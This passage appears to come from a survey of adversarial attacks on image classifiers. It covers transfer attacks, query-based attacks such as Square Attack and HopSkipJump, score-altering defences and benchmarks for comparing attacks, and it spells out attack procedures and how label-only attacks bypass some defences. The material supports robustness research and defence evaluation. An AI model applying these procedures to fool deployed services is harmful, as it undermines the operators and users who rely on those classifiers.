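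Even the weakest untargeted attacks have a success rate of about 40% against the adversarially trained network, probably because the benchmark counts every wrong answer, including those the network would have given without an attack. The targeted results support this explanation. An image that the network already misclassifies rarely lands in the attacker's chosen class, and no targeted attack except OPS exceeded 0.3%. OPS reached 45.2%, so far above the rest that the figure needs an independent check.

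Wang and colleagues also found that many papers had compared their attacks with the wrong baselines. VMI, an older method that corrects each gradient using the gradients of neighbouring points, averages 54.6% on the seven ordinary networks. Two later attacks of the same kind, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 31.5% and 37.7%. Augmentation attacks tend to be stronger than attacks that only change the gradient rule, yet several papers had compared a new augmentation attack with gradient-rule attacks. MaskBlock, which hides parts of the image in turn, averages 39.9%. This is better than plain momentum but far below the 76.4% of DEM, an earlier method that averages over several resized copies. Wang and colleagues recommend first comparing attacks within the same category.

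They also ask researchers to report how much computation each attack uses, because many recent attacks improve by averaging more gradients. Their own benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so some of the differences in the table come from extra computation.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) shows why comparisons between attacks need to account for computation. Its attack adds noise to the high frequencies of the image and blends gradients at several resolutions. From one source model, it fooled eight older defences on an average of 68.1% of images, compared with 17.1% for DI and 32.8% for Admix. But it made 20 altered copies of the image per step, while DI made one. A fairer comparison is with BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image and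 also used 20 copies. The new attack's lead over BSR was 23.6 points from that source model, as the abstract reports, but 16.2, 12.0 and 2.8 points from the other three.

### What happens at the usual budget

All these experiments used 16/255, four times the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet. *RobustBlack* criticises the habit of using such large budgets, along with the use of small or undefended targets, and argues that it has also distorted theories of why perturbations transfer. The paper tests 13 black-box attacks under RobustBench's rules, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. Nine use only transfer, two use only queries, and two combine source models with queries. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack changes the model's answer.

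The first experiment used two ResNet-50 targets, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Perturbations made on an ordinary WideResNet fooled the ordinary target on 57.77% of images with momentum, 71.31% with DI and 90.11% with LGV. Against the adversarially trained target, the rates were 1.53%, 1.94% and 1.33%. The paper's best-known figure, a fall from 87.39% to 2.17% for LGV, compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, so both architecture and training differ. Architecture doesn't explain the fall, though, because the first experiment also found a large fall when both targets were ResNet-50s.

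With the perturbation budget raised to 16/255, LGV succeeded on 15.16% of images against the robust ResNet-50, and running it for five times as many steps increased that to only 16.39%. TREMBA had the highest success rate at that budget among attacks that used a source model, at 32.67%. It trains a generator on several source models and then uses queries to search the generator's small input space.

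The paper then tests nine robust models from RobustBench. AutoAttack succeeded on between 25% and 51% of images, depending on the model, but no pure transfer attack from an ordinary source model exceeded 3% on any of them. Models that withstood AutoAttack better also tended to withstand transfer better, though not among the best four. One of these four combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded on nearly the same share of images against this mixture (25.48%) as against Swin-L, a robust transformer (25.98%). But most of the transfer attacks succeeded on two to four times as many images against the mixture as against Swin-L, probably because the mixture's ordinary network resembles the attacker's ordinary source model.

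### A robust source for a robust target

*RobustBlack* also repeats the attacks with adversarially trained sources. Attacks that need one source used a robust WideResNet-101-2, and those that need several also used Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. This raised success against robust targets by about 6.5 percentage points on average (the paper gives both 6.49 and 6.42). Each pair of figures in the table is the success rate with ordinary sources and then with robust ones. BASES is a query-assisted attack that adjusts the weights of its source models.

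| Target | AutoAttack | Momentum | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 51.62% → 15.96% | 87.39% → 81.34% | 81.08% → 17.94% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 2.36% → 11.95% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.60% → 9.67% | 1.05% → 1.60% | 1.16% → 12.02% |
| Robust and ordinary mixture | 25.48% | 2.00% → 7.59% | 2.57% → 4.90% | 4.77% → 11.77% |
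| Robust Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.51% → 8.94% | 1.10% → 1.57% | 1.26% → 12.55% |

A robust source model therefore makes the attack more effective against a robust target but less effective against an ordinary one. To find out why, *RobustBlack* measures the angle between source and target gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets align more closely with those of robust sources than with those of ordinary sources, even when the architectures are very different. By the formula at the start of this section, closer alignment makes each step more effective.

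LGV barely gained from a robust source because its extra training destroyed the source's robustness. Ten saved copies of the robust WideResNet all had 0% robust accuracy. Ghost networks also produce many models from one, but they make small random changes to the network's internal connections instead of retraining it. Their copies kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%, and attack success against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. LGV with a robust source still succeeded on 81.34% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50, as one would expect if its copies had become ordinary models again.

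Augmentation mattered much less than the choice of source model. With the robust WideResNet as the source, momentum alone fooled Swin-L on 8.94% of images, compared with 8.72% for DI, 8.21% for Admix and 6.78% for TI. Against the robust ResNet-18, DI and Admix improved on momentum by only one to two percentage points, whereas each had added about 13 or 14 points when both the source and the target ResNet-50 were ordinary models. A likely reason is that augmentation removes features peculiar to one source model, but not those that ordinary models share and robust models lack.

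### Re-weighting the sources with a few queries

An attacker with several sources has to decide how much each should count. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, let the target's scores decide. Their method, BASES, gives each source model fᵢ a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses PGD to find the image x′ within the budget that minimises

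Σ wᵢ · L(fᵢ(x′), t)

where L is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and t is the class the attacker wants. Different weights give different images. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Give every source the same weight, compute the image and query the target.
2. If the image fails, pick one source and compute two new images, one with its weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered.
3. Query the target with both and keep the weights that bring its answer closer to t.
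4. Move on to another source, and stop as soon as an image succeeds.

With 20 sources, the search covers 20 numbers instead of the 150,528 colour values in a typical ImageNet input. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, attributes the large reduction in queries to this small search space. Against three ordinary ImageNet networks, BASES reached more than 90% targeted success with an average of three queries per image, and more than 99% untargeted success with one or two. It also fooled Google's image-recognition service on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries. Because the untargeted average was below two, the first image, with equal weights, must often have been enough, so the re-weighting matters most for targeted attacks.

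It is less clear that re-weighting helps against robust models. With robust sources, BASES had the highest success rate against Swin-L in *RobustBlack*, 12.55%. But the momentum attack reached 8.94% from a single robust source without any queries, so most of the gain came from the source's robustness. BASES also had the advantage of including Swin-B among its sources, which the same researchers had trained in much the same way as Swin-L. Against the robust ResNet-18, which had no such similar model among the sources, BASES did slightly worse than momentum. Quadrupling BASES's computation with ordinary sources didn't help either, and left its success rate at 2.56% against the robust ResNet-50.

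### Models that combine images and text

Transfer attacks also exist for vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input. Many of these models learn to place an image and its matching caption close together in a shared vector space, and attackers try to move the two apart in that space instead of changing a class score. Wang and colleagues describe several designs. VLAttack alternates between altering the image and altering the text, while other attacks augment sets of matching images and captions or use altered text to guide the image perturbation.

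The review does not give success rates for these attacks. *RobustBlack* leaves out CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, on the grounds that research on robust versions is too new for a benchmark. So neither paper tests whether transfer drops as sharply against robust vision-language models as against robust image classifiers.

### Reading a failure and a success

A failed transfer attack is almost no evidence that a defence works. On the robust ResNet-50, the best pure transfer attack from an ordinary source model succeeded on 2.92% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84%. An evaluator who relied on transfer would have missed more than nine tenths of the images on which a white-box attack can succeed. Even with robust source models, black-box attacks succeeded at most about half as often as AutoAttack on the largest models.

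Failed transfer matters when the question is whether attackers without access to the model can exploit it today. *RobustBlack* concludes that adversarial training is a good basic protection for models behind an online service. This holds only while attackers have no better source model for crafting perturbations, and each robust model that researchers publish can become one.

A successful transfer attack is much more informative to an evaluator than a failed one. The altered image lies within the budget, so a white-box attack on the same model could have found it. If it didn't, its search was too weak, and the measured robust accuracy was too high. A few such images are normal, since every attack misses some. But when transfer works on many images where a white-box attack failed, the target's gradient is probably misleading. Papernot and colleagues saw this pattern when they attacked their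 defended MNIST model, and *RobustBlack* attributes that result to gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients.

The evaluator has to compare the two attacks image by image, because the totals don't show whether the transfer attack broke images that the white-box attack missed. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack breaks only 30. If the white-box attack failed on 20 of those 30, robust accuracy is at most 58%, not 60%.

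The test also depends on a suitable source model. If a defence adds a gradient-spoiling component to an adversarially trained network, perturbations from an ordinary source will fail even if the component offers no protection, because the underlying network already resists them. A better source is the same network without the component, which an evaluator with full access can usually build. Evaluators used such a source to lower the robust accuracy of the network with a differential-equation block on RobustBench.

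## What can an attacker find with queries alone?

Transfer attacks fail when no source model resembles the target. An attacker who can send images to the target and read its outputs doesn't need a source model, because the outputs show which changes to an image help the attack. Queries are also useful to an evaluator who has full access to a model but can't get an informative gradient from it. The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the target returns a score for every class, only the top score, or just a label.

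### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the target returns all its scores, and the attacker turns them into a loss f(x). The oldest way to estimate the slope of f is to change one pixel value at a time by a small amount h in both directions:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. These central finite differences take two queries per pixel value, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image and about 301,000 for a 224 by 224 photograph. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient in a single backward pass. *ZOO* (2017) used this kind of estimate and claimed results comparable to Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, though with more iterations.

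Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once, along random directions. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisation methods that need no derivatives:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ ( f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ) · uᵢ

The n directions uᵢ have independent, normally distributed entries, and σ sets how far from x the queries lie. The estimate ĝ weights each direction by how much the loss rises along it, and the parts of the directions unrelated to the gradient cancel on average. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the sign of ĝ.

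The only difference in simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is that every entry of uᵢ is +1 or −1. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used it to test defences.

For a linear loss with gradient g over d pixel values, both estimates are right on average but very noisy. The total variance is (d + 1)‖g‖²/n for NES and (d − 1)‖g‖²/n for SPSA. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then roughly

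1 / √(1 + d/n)

For a CIFAR-10 image, a gradient estimated from 50 pairs of queries along random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the true gradient. With 3,072 pairs, as many queries as a full set of finite differences, the similarity rises to 0.71, whereas finite differences would be exact on a linear loss. Random directions therefore don't provide more information per query, but they let the attacker change every pixel after 100 queries, adjust the direction as the gradient changes, and stop as soon as an image fools the target.

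Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. With 256 estimates per step, the network's accuracy fell from 75% to 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 8,192 estimates, it fell to 0% under both SPSA and NES, and to 10% under ZOO. The variance formulas predict the near tie between SPSA and NES. ZOO probably did badly with small batches because it updates single coordinates, and 300 steps of 256 estimates can reach at most about half of a photograph's 150,528 values.

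### How far apart should the queries be?

NES doesn't estimate the gradient of f itself. Its average is the gradient of a blurred loss,

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σu) ]

which is the mean of f over a cloud of points around x. The smoothing radius σ controls the blur. The toy defence that rounds a pixel of 0.42 to 0.4 shows why it matters. With σ = 0.01, only about one query in 740 gets past 0.45, where the pixel starts to round to 0.5, and the blurred loss has a slope of 0.04. With σ = 0.05, the slope is almost exactly 1, the value that BPDA supplied by assumption.

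A large radius also has a drawback, because the blurred loss can differ more from the real one, by up to σL√d if f changes by at most L per unit of distance. A small radius keeps the two close, but jumps and flat stretches in the loss then disrupt the estimate as they do a true gradient. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES works better on some networks than on others, and suggests that non-smooth networks make its estimates unstable.

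### Square Attack

Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a slope at all. It proposes a large random change, asks the target for its scores, and keeps the change if the margin between the right class and the best wrong one has shrunk. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give this procedure for an L∞ budget:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding either +ε or −ε to each colour channel of each stripe at random.
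2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. In each colour channel, set the perturbation in the whole square to either +ε or −ε.
4. Clip the pixels to their valid range and query the target.
5. Keep the new image if the margin is smaller, otherwise go back, and stop once the target gives a wrong answer.

Apart from clipped pixels, every candidate changes every pixel value by the full budget, as successful L∞ perturbations usually do. The attack uses squares because convolutional networks process images in small square patches. A 4 by 4 block of changed pixels completely covers four of the 3 by 3 patches that a typical filter processes, while a 2 by 8 strip, which also has 16 pixels, covers none.

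The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as PGD's step size can. On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image, or 50 by 50 pixels. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, which reduces the side to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and then 3 pixels. The schedule scales with the length of the run, so in AutoAttack's 5,000-query run each halving comes after half as many queries. The fifth halving comes a fifth of the way through the run, which leaves the rest for fine adjustments.

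Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much each choice helps on an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05. The full attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 91 when it started from random noise instead of stripes, and 339 when the pixels it changed were scattered instead of grouped in squares, with the number of pixels kept the same. Against another undefended network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

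A variant of the attack provably reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero eventually, but the proof assumes a smooth loss and ignores the perturbation budget. Such a point also need not be an adversarial example, so a failed run of the attack is no more evidence of robustness than a failed run of PGD.

### When the target reveals only a label

Ilyas and colleagues show that an attack needs more queries when the model returns less information. They attacked an ImageNet network with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each image.

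| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

The quoted starting price for one commercial service is $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 if the attacker sees all the scores and about $6,500 if the attacker sees only labels.

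If the model returns only the top class's score, the attacker can't see the target class's score while another class is ahead. The attack therefore starts from a picture of the target class and moves it gradually closer to the original image, using NES to keep the target class on top. Ilyas and colleagues used this approach against Google's image-recognition service, which returned scores for only some classes. When only labels were available, they added random noise to the current image many times and used the number of times the target class still came out on top as a substitute for its score. Each NES estimate needs many such scores and each score needs many queries, so the total runs into millions.

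Other label-only attacks avoid the substitute score by working along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge proposed the first well-known one, the Boundary Attack, in 2018. It starts from any image that the target misclassifies, such as random noise. At each step, it moves in a random direction while keeping the same distance from the original image, then moves slightly closer and queries the target. If the answer is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it tries another direction. It takes larger steps when most attempts succeed and smaller ones when most fail.

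HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proposed in 2019, chooses its direction more carefully. It repeats three stages.

First, a binary search finds the boundary on the line between the original image and the current adversarial one. In the toy defence, suppose the original pixel is 0.42 and the adversarial one is 0.62. The search tries the midpoint, 0.52, which fools the classifier. It then tries 0.47, which also does, 0.445, which doesn't, and 0.4575 and 0.45125, which both do. These five queries narrow the interval from 0.2 to about 0.006. The flat loss that stopped PGD doesn't affect this search, which uses only the classifier's decisions.

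Second, the attack estimates the normal, the direction that leads most directly across the boundary:

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + δu_b) · u_b

The point x′ lies on the boundary, the B directions u_b are random, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the altered image fools the target and −1 if it doesn't. The sum adds the directions that fool the target and subtracts the others, so it points roughly along the normal to the boundary. Third, the attack takes a long step along v, halving it if necessary until the image fools the target, and starts again with a new binary search.

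A label is surprisingly informative where the boundary is nearly flat. With 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, v has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the true normal, about the same as NES achieves with 100 queries and full scores. However, the label-only attacker has to return to the boundary each time, because labels stop changing even a short way from it. The attack's early rounds also use images far outside the perturbation budget, because it starts from a large perturbation and looks for the smallest one.

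### When do queries beat PGD?

The clearest cases come from models on which a single run of PGD gets stuck. Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 changes to attack an MNIST model that had been adversarially trained against L∞ changes. They also attacked models defended by logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training, and by clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of different images. The table shows robust accuracy, with the number of PGD restarts in brackets.

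| Model | Budget | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for L∞ | 2.5 in L2 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100) | 2.4% |
| MNIST, logit pairing | 0.3 in L∞ | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000) | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 0.3 in L∞ | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000) | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 16/255 in L∞ | 2.8% | 0.0% (100) | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 16/255 in L∞ | 27.0% | 1.7% (100) | 7.2% |

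Square Attack used one run of 10,000 queries on the first model and 20,000 on the others. It beat a single PGD run every time, but PGD with enough restarts did better on three of the five models. The gradients of the logit defences were therefore still of some use, but an attack that followed them often got stuck. The attacker could get past this either by restarting thousands of times or by making larger moves.

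Square Attack also did well against two strong MNIST models, using perturbations of up to 0.3 in L∞, the norm used in their training. It lowered the robust accuracy of a model trained with TRADES to 92.58%, below the best white-box result of 93.33%, and that of an adversarially trained model to 88.25%, just above the best white-box result of 88.13%. However, it needed 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

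Uesato and colleagues report larger drops with SPSA, but they compared it with weaker attacks. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more typical pixel values before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 75% against FGSM images computed on the undefended network and 10% against SPSA. On ImageNet at 2/255, a classifier protected by JPEG compression had 15% accuracy against PGD images from the undefended network and 0% against SPSA. The 75% and 15% figures come from transfer attacks, so they don't show that SPSA beats PGD run on the defended model. Plain PGD was hardly an option, though, because JPEG compression has no useful derivative and the gradient vanishes in PixelDefend's long inner loop. The PixelDefend result also rests on only 100 images, because each query was so slow.

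On an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD was a stronger attack than SPSA. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, even though SPSA used 8,192 estimates per step. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

The shape of the loss explains both results. A gradient describes an infinitely small neighbourhood, while a pair of queries measures the change over a finite distance. Queries can therefore find the overall slope that the gradient misses when the loss is flat or jagged at small scales but falls steadily across the whole budget. Square Attack takes even larger steps, changing pixels by up to twice the budget, and checks only whether the margin improved. If the loss is smooth at every scale within the budget, as it seems to be for many adversarially trained networks, the gradient is accurate. It also gives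 the slope for every pixel value at once, while a query attacker needs thousands of evaluations to estimate it roughly. For an evaluator with full access, a query attack that beats a gradient attack is therefore a sign that the gradient may be misleading.

### Defences aimed at the search

Companies that offer models online want these searches to fail, and several defences change the answers the model returns rather than its decisions. The simplest add noise to the input, the features inside the network or the logits.

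Suppose a defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit, and a new square reduces the true margin by 0.5. Comparing two margins involves four noisy logits, so the error has a standard deviation of 2, and the attacker judges the square correctly only 60% of the time. Averaging 16 answers for each image raises that to 84%, but takes 32 queries instead of two. The noise slows the attack, but an attacker with enough queries can average it out.

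Other defences alter the scores more cleverly. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random factor between 0.5 and 10, so scores from two queries are no longer comparable. In principle, an attacker could cancel the factor by using the ratio of logit differences from the DLR loss, if the returned probabilities are precise enough. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts the scores so that the loss slopes the wrong way over short intervals but still follows its true trend over longer ones.

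Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, want the scores to mislead the attacker consistently. Their defence looks for a probability vector p̃ to return in place of the true vector p:

minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ 0.5

Here f is the true margin between the two highest probabilities, and f̃ is the margin the attacker sees. A negative dot product means that following the visible gradient makes the attacker's position worse. The defence computes how the logits respond to the pixels, works out which visible gradient would most oppose the true one, and searches for probabilities that come close to producing it. If another class ends up with the highest probability, the defence swaps that probability with the original class's, so the predicted class never changes.

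The table shows attack success rates against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with at most 1,000 queries per image. The L∞ budget is 0.05 and the L2 budget is 1. SignHunter and Bandits, two other score-based attacks, use the L∞ budget.

| Defence | Square, L∞ | Square, L2 | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 87.76% | 98.97% | 98.03% |
| Noise on the input | 80.52% | 24.92% | 66.49% | 41.47% |
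| Noise on the logits | 64.09% | 20.98% | 38.83% | 47.70% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.31% | 12.76% | 21.06% | 25.11% |
| AAA | 43.41% | 9.77% | 32.09% | 38.08% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.71% | 4.15% | 14.53% | 28.12% |

Gradient Confusion does best in three of the four columns. The exception is Square Attack in L∞ on a vision transformer for ImageNet, which AAA held to 26.74% and Gradient Confusion to 33.83%.

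It is less clear why the defence works. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the visible gradient was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A step in a direction 27 degrees off still has 89% of the effect of an exact step. Javeri and colleagues show that, for very small random steps, the chance of misjudging a proposal is the angle divided by 180 degrees, or 15% here. That error rate seems too low to explain the drop in the attack's success rate from 99% to 31%. Perhaps the returned scores also jump between neighbouring images, since the defence solves a new optimisation problem for each one.

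The theory doesn't settle the matter. One theorem gives an upper limit on how large the loss gradient can still be after a given number of steps, and the defence raises that limit when the dot product is negative. But an attack isn't necessarily slower when the limit is higher, and an average angle below 90 degrees suggests that the dot product is usually positive. The other theorem gives a minimum rate of misjudged proposals, minus a correction that grows with the step size and the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image with an angle of 27 degrees, and with curvature constants equal to the gradient lengths, the minimum drops below zero once steps exceed about 0.00006, so it guarantees nothing at the step sizes Square Attack uses, which change pixels by up to 0.1.

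### Did the adaptive tests go far enough?

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One averages ten answers to each query, as EOT does against random defences. The other, PendulumAttack, reverses direction when progress stalls, to escape the artificial dips that a defence like AAA creates.

| Defence | Averaging | PendulumAttack | Better of the two |
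|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

Gradient Confusion has the lowest worst-case attack success rate, but the test against averaging shows very little. The defence is deterministic, so repeating a query ten times returns the same answer each time, and averaging wastes nine tenths of the attacker's queries. Plain Square Attack in L∞ succeeded on 33.83% of images, more than either adaptive version, although the comparison is loose because the norm for the adaptive results isn't stated. Neither adaptive attack uses knowledge of how Gradient Confusion chooses its scores. The limit of 1,000 queries is also a fifth of what AutoAttack allows Square Attack.

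Gradient Confusion never changes the predicted class, so an image fools the defended model exactly when it fools the undefended one. The true robust accuracy at any budget is therefore the same with and without the defence. On the CIFAR-10 network it must be below 1%, since Square Attack alone broke 99.38% of images before the defence was added. With the defence, Square Attack in L∞ still broke almost a third of images, and its successes took only 11 queries on average, so a few crude patterns were enough to fool the model on those images.

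The same argument covers random logit scaling, which multiplies all logits by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. Noise can change a label near the boundary, but it hardly moves the boundary. These defences hide adversarial examples from a search that relies on scores, but do little or nothing against an attacker who ignores them. HopSkipJump would get the same answers from a model with Gradient Confusion as from one without it. Javeri and colleagues didn't test a label-only attack. An attacker could also train a substitute on the labels, or craft perturbations on another model and use the target only to check them.

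In tests by Javeri and colleagues, the defence made score-based attacks less likely to succeed within 1,000 queries. These results don't establish their broader claims that it is state-of-the-art and holds up even against sophisticated adaptive attacks. The defence can help a service that limits its users to a few hundred queries. But returning labels alone could protect the service better, so the defence makes sense only where customers need the scores, which it makes less accurate. On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58 in L1, where the largest possible difference is 2. That is above the intended limit of 0.5, possibly because the defence rescales the probabilities after solving for them.

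Services that preprocess images before classifying them face a similar problem. *RobustBlack* cites work in which preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker didn't know about it, but attacks designed around the preprocessing easily overcame it.

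## How do researchers decide which attack is stronger?

Papers that propose an attack almost always report that it beats earlier ones. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that each paper chooses its own models, code for the older attacks and limit on computation, so the claims can't be compared. When they ran more than 100 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under one set of rules, only a few outperformed the rest.

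### What has to be equal

To compare two attacks, researchers must run them on the same model and images, with the same norm, budget and attacker access. On 100 images, chance alone can shift a success rate near 50% by about ten points. Using the same images for both attacks makes the comparison more precise, because an image that is easy for one attack is usually easy for the other.

Computation is harder to equalise because the amount of work per step varies. Most attacks make one forward and one backward pass per step, but some implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack make two backward passes, one for each of the two logits they compare. AttackBench therefore wraps the model in code that counts every pass and stops the attack after 2,000. Many attacks return only the last adversarial example they find, so AttackBench also keeps the best one.

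Restarts count towards the 2,000-pass limit. In one software library, Auto-PGD restarts five times by default, while the original code runs once. The library's version used up its passes on restarts at large perturbation budgets and never reached the smaller ones. Its AttackBench score for L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 was 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code.

An attack's settings also affect its score. On ImageNet, two implementations of Auto-PGD scored 97% and 39.1% in L∞. Cinà and colleagues note that the better one uses the DLR loss and the other cross-entropy, though such a large gap may have other causes. They left nearly every attack on its default settings, which favours attacks that need no tuning. They made an exception for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which normally takes 10,000 steps for each value of its constant c. Limited to 2,000 passes, it scored 62.5% in L∞ on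 CIFAR-10, about the same as single-step FGSM. The benchmark therefore ranks attacks by what they achieve in 2,000 passes, and a slower attack might do better with more.

### The same attacks, different winners

Even when two attacks are tested under identical conditions, which attack is stronger can depend on the measure. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly. Attack A needs perturbations of size 1, 4 and 3 to fool it, and attack B needs 2, 2 and 5. Attack A has the smaller mean perturbation (about 2.7, compared with 3), but attack B has the smaller median (2, compared with 3).

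| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with no limit on size | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 67% | 100% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 67% | 33% | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 0% | 33% | A |
| Median perturbation | 3 | 2 | B |
| Mean perturbation | 2.67 | 3 | A |

The robustness-perturbation curve avoids choosing one budget. It plots the robust accuracy ρ(ε) that an attack leaves at every budget ε, starting from the accuracy on unaltered images, ρ(0). A stronger attack pushes the curve down faster and leaves a smaller area under it. To judge how small the area could be, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. In the example, these are 1, 2 and 3. The pool's own curve reaches zero at ε₀ = 3, and the areas run from 0 to there:

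area(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε

The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) of attack a is then

AOI(a) = ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area(a) ) / ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area(best of pool) )

An attack scores 0 if it finds nothing below ε₀, and 1 if it matches the best of the pool on every image. In the example, the areas are 7/3 for A, 7/3 for B and 2 for the best of the pool, so A and B each score (3 − 7/3) / (3 − 2) = 0.67, and together they score 1.

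Counting how much of ε₀ each attack leaves unused gives the same result. Across the three images, A leaves 2, 0 and 0, B leaves 1, 1 and 0, and the best of the pool leaves 2, 1 and 0. A and B therefore each total 2, which is two thirds of the pool's 3, though they divide it differently among the images.

The index depends heavily on the most robust image. If a fourth image needs a perturbation of 30 under either attack, ε₀ rises to 30 and the scores rise to 0.98 for A and 0.96 for B, although neither attack has improved on the first three images. A score of 99% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are within 1% of the smallest known ones.

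AttackBench averages the index over five models for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The highest-scoring attacks on CIFAR-10 were σ-zero in L0 (98.4%), primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) in L1 (93.2%), and targeted Auto-PGD in L∞ (97.6%). In L2, Auto-PGD tied at 92.9% with decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which adjusts the perturbation's direction and size separately. Auto-PGD works within a fixed budget, so Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step, and all the winners change their step size as they run. None scored 100%, so a combination of attacks finds smaller perturbations than any one of them.

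### Choosing a set of attacks within a budget

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the index to choose combinations of attacks. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including PDPGD, σ-zero, DDN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts the budget for each image as it runs. Each attack can also aim at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and all but two (DDN is one of them) can restart from five random points. A run takes at most 1,000 queries, where forward and backward passes each count as one. A greedy procedure then builds the set:

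1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every possible addition or extension, in units of 100 queries, compute how much the average index would rise on a group of training models.
3. Divide each rise by the number of extra queries and make the change with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until the total budget runs out or no change helps.

Suppose attack A from the example needs 1,000 queries and attack B needs 2,000. The procedure picks A first, for a gain of 0.67, and B then adds only 0.33 for twice as many queries. Scionis and colleagues recorded the set at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each set extends the previous one, so an evaluator can start with the 4,000-query set and continue later.

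They built the sets on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The average index on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points. This is a fairly mild test of generalisation, because seven of the 13 test models come from the same source as a training model for the same dataset.

The table compares the 12,000-query sets with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns use the standard budget for each norm.

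| Norm | Average AOI, AutoAttack | Average AOI, chosen set | Models where the set's AOI is at least as high | Models where the set's robust accuracy is at least as low | Average robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 97.14% | 99.56% | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 99.23% | 99.57% | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

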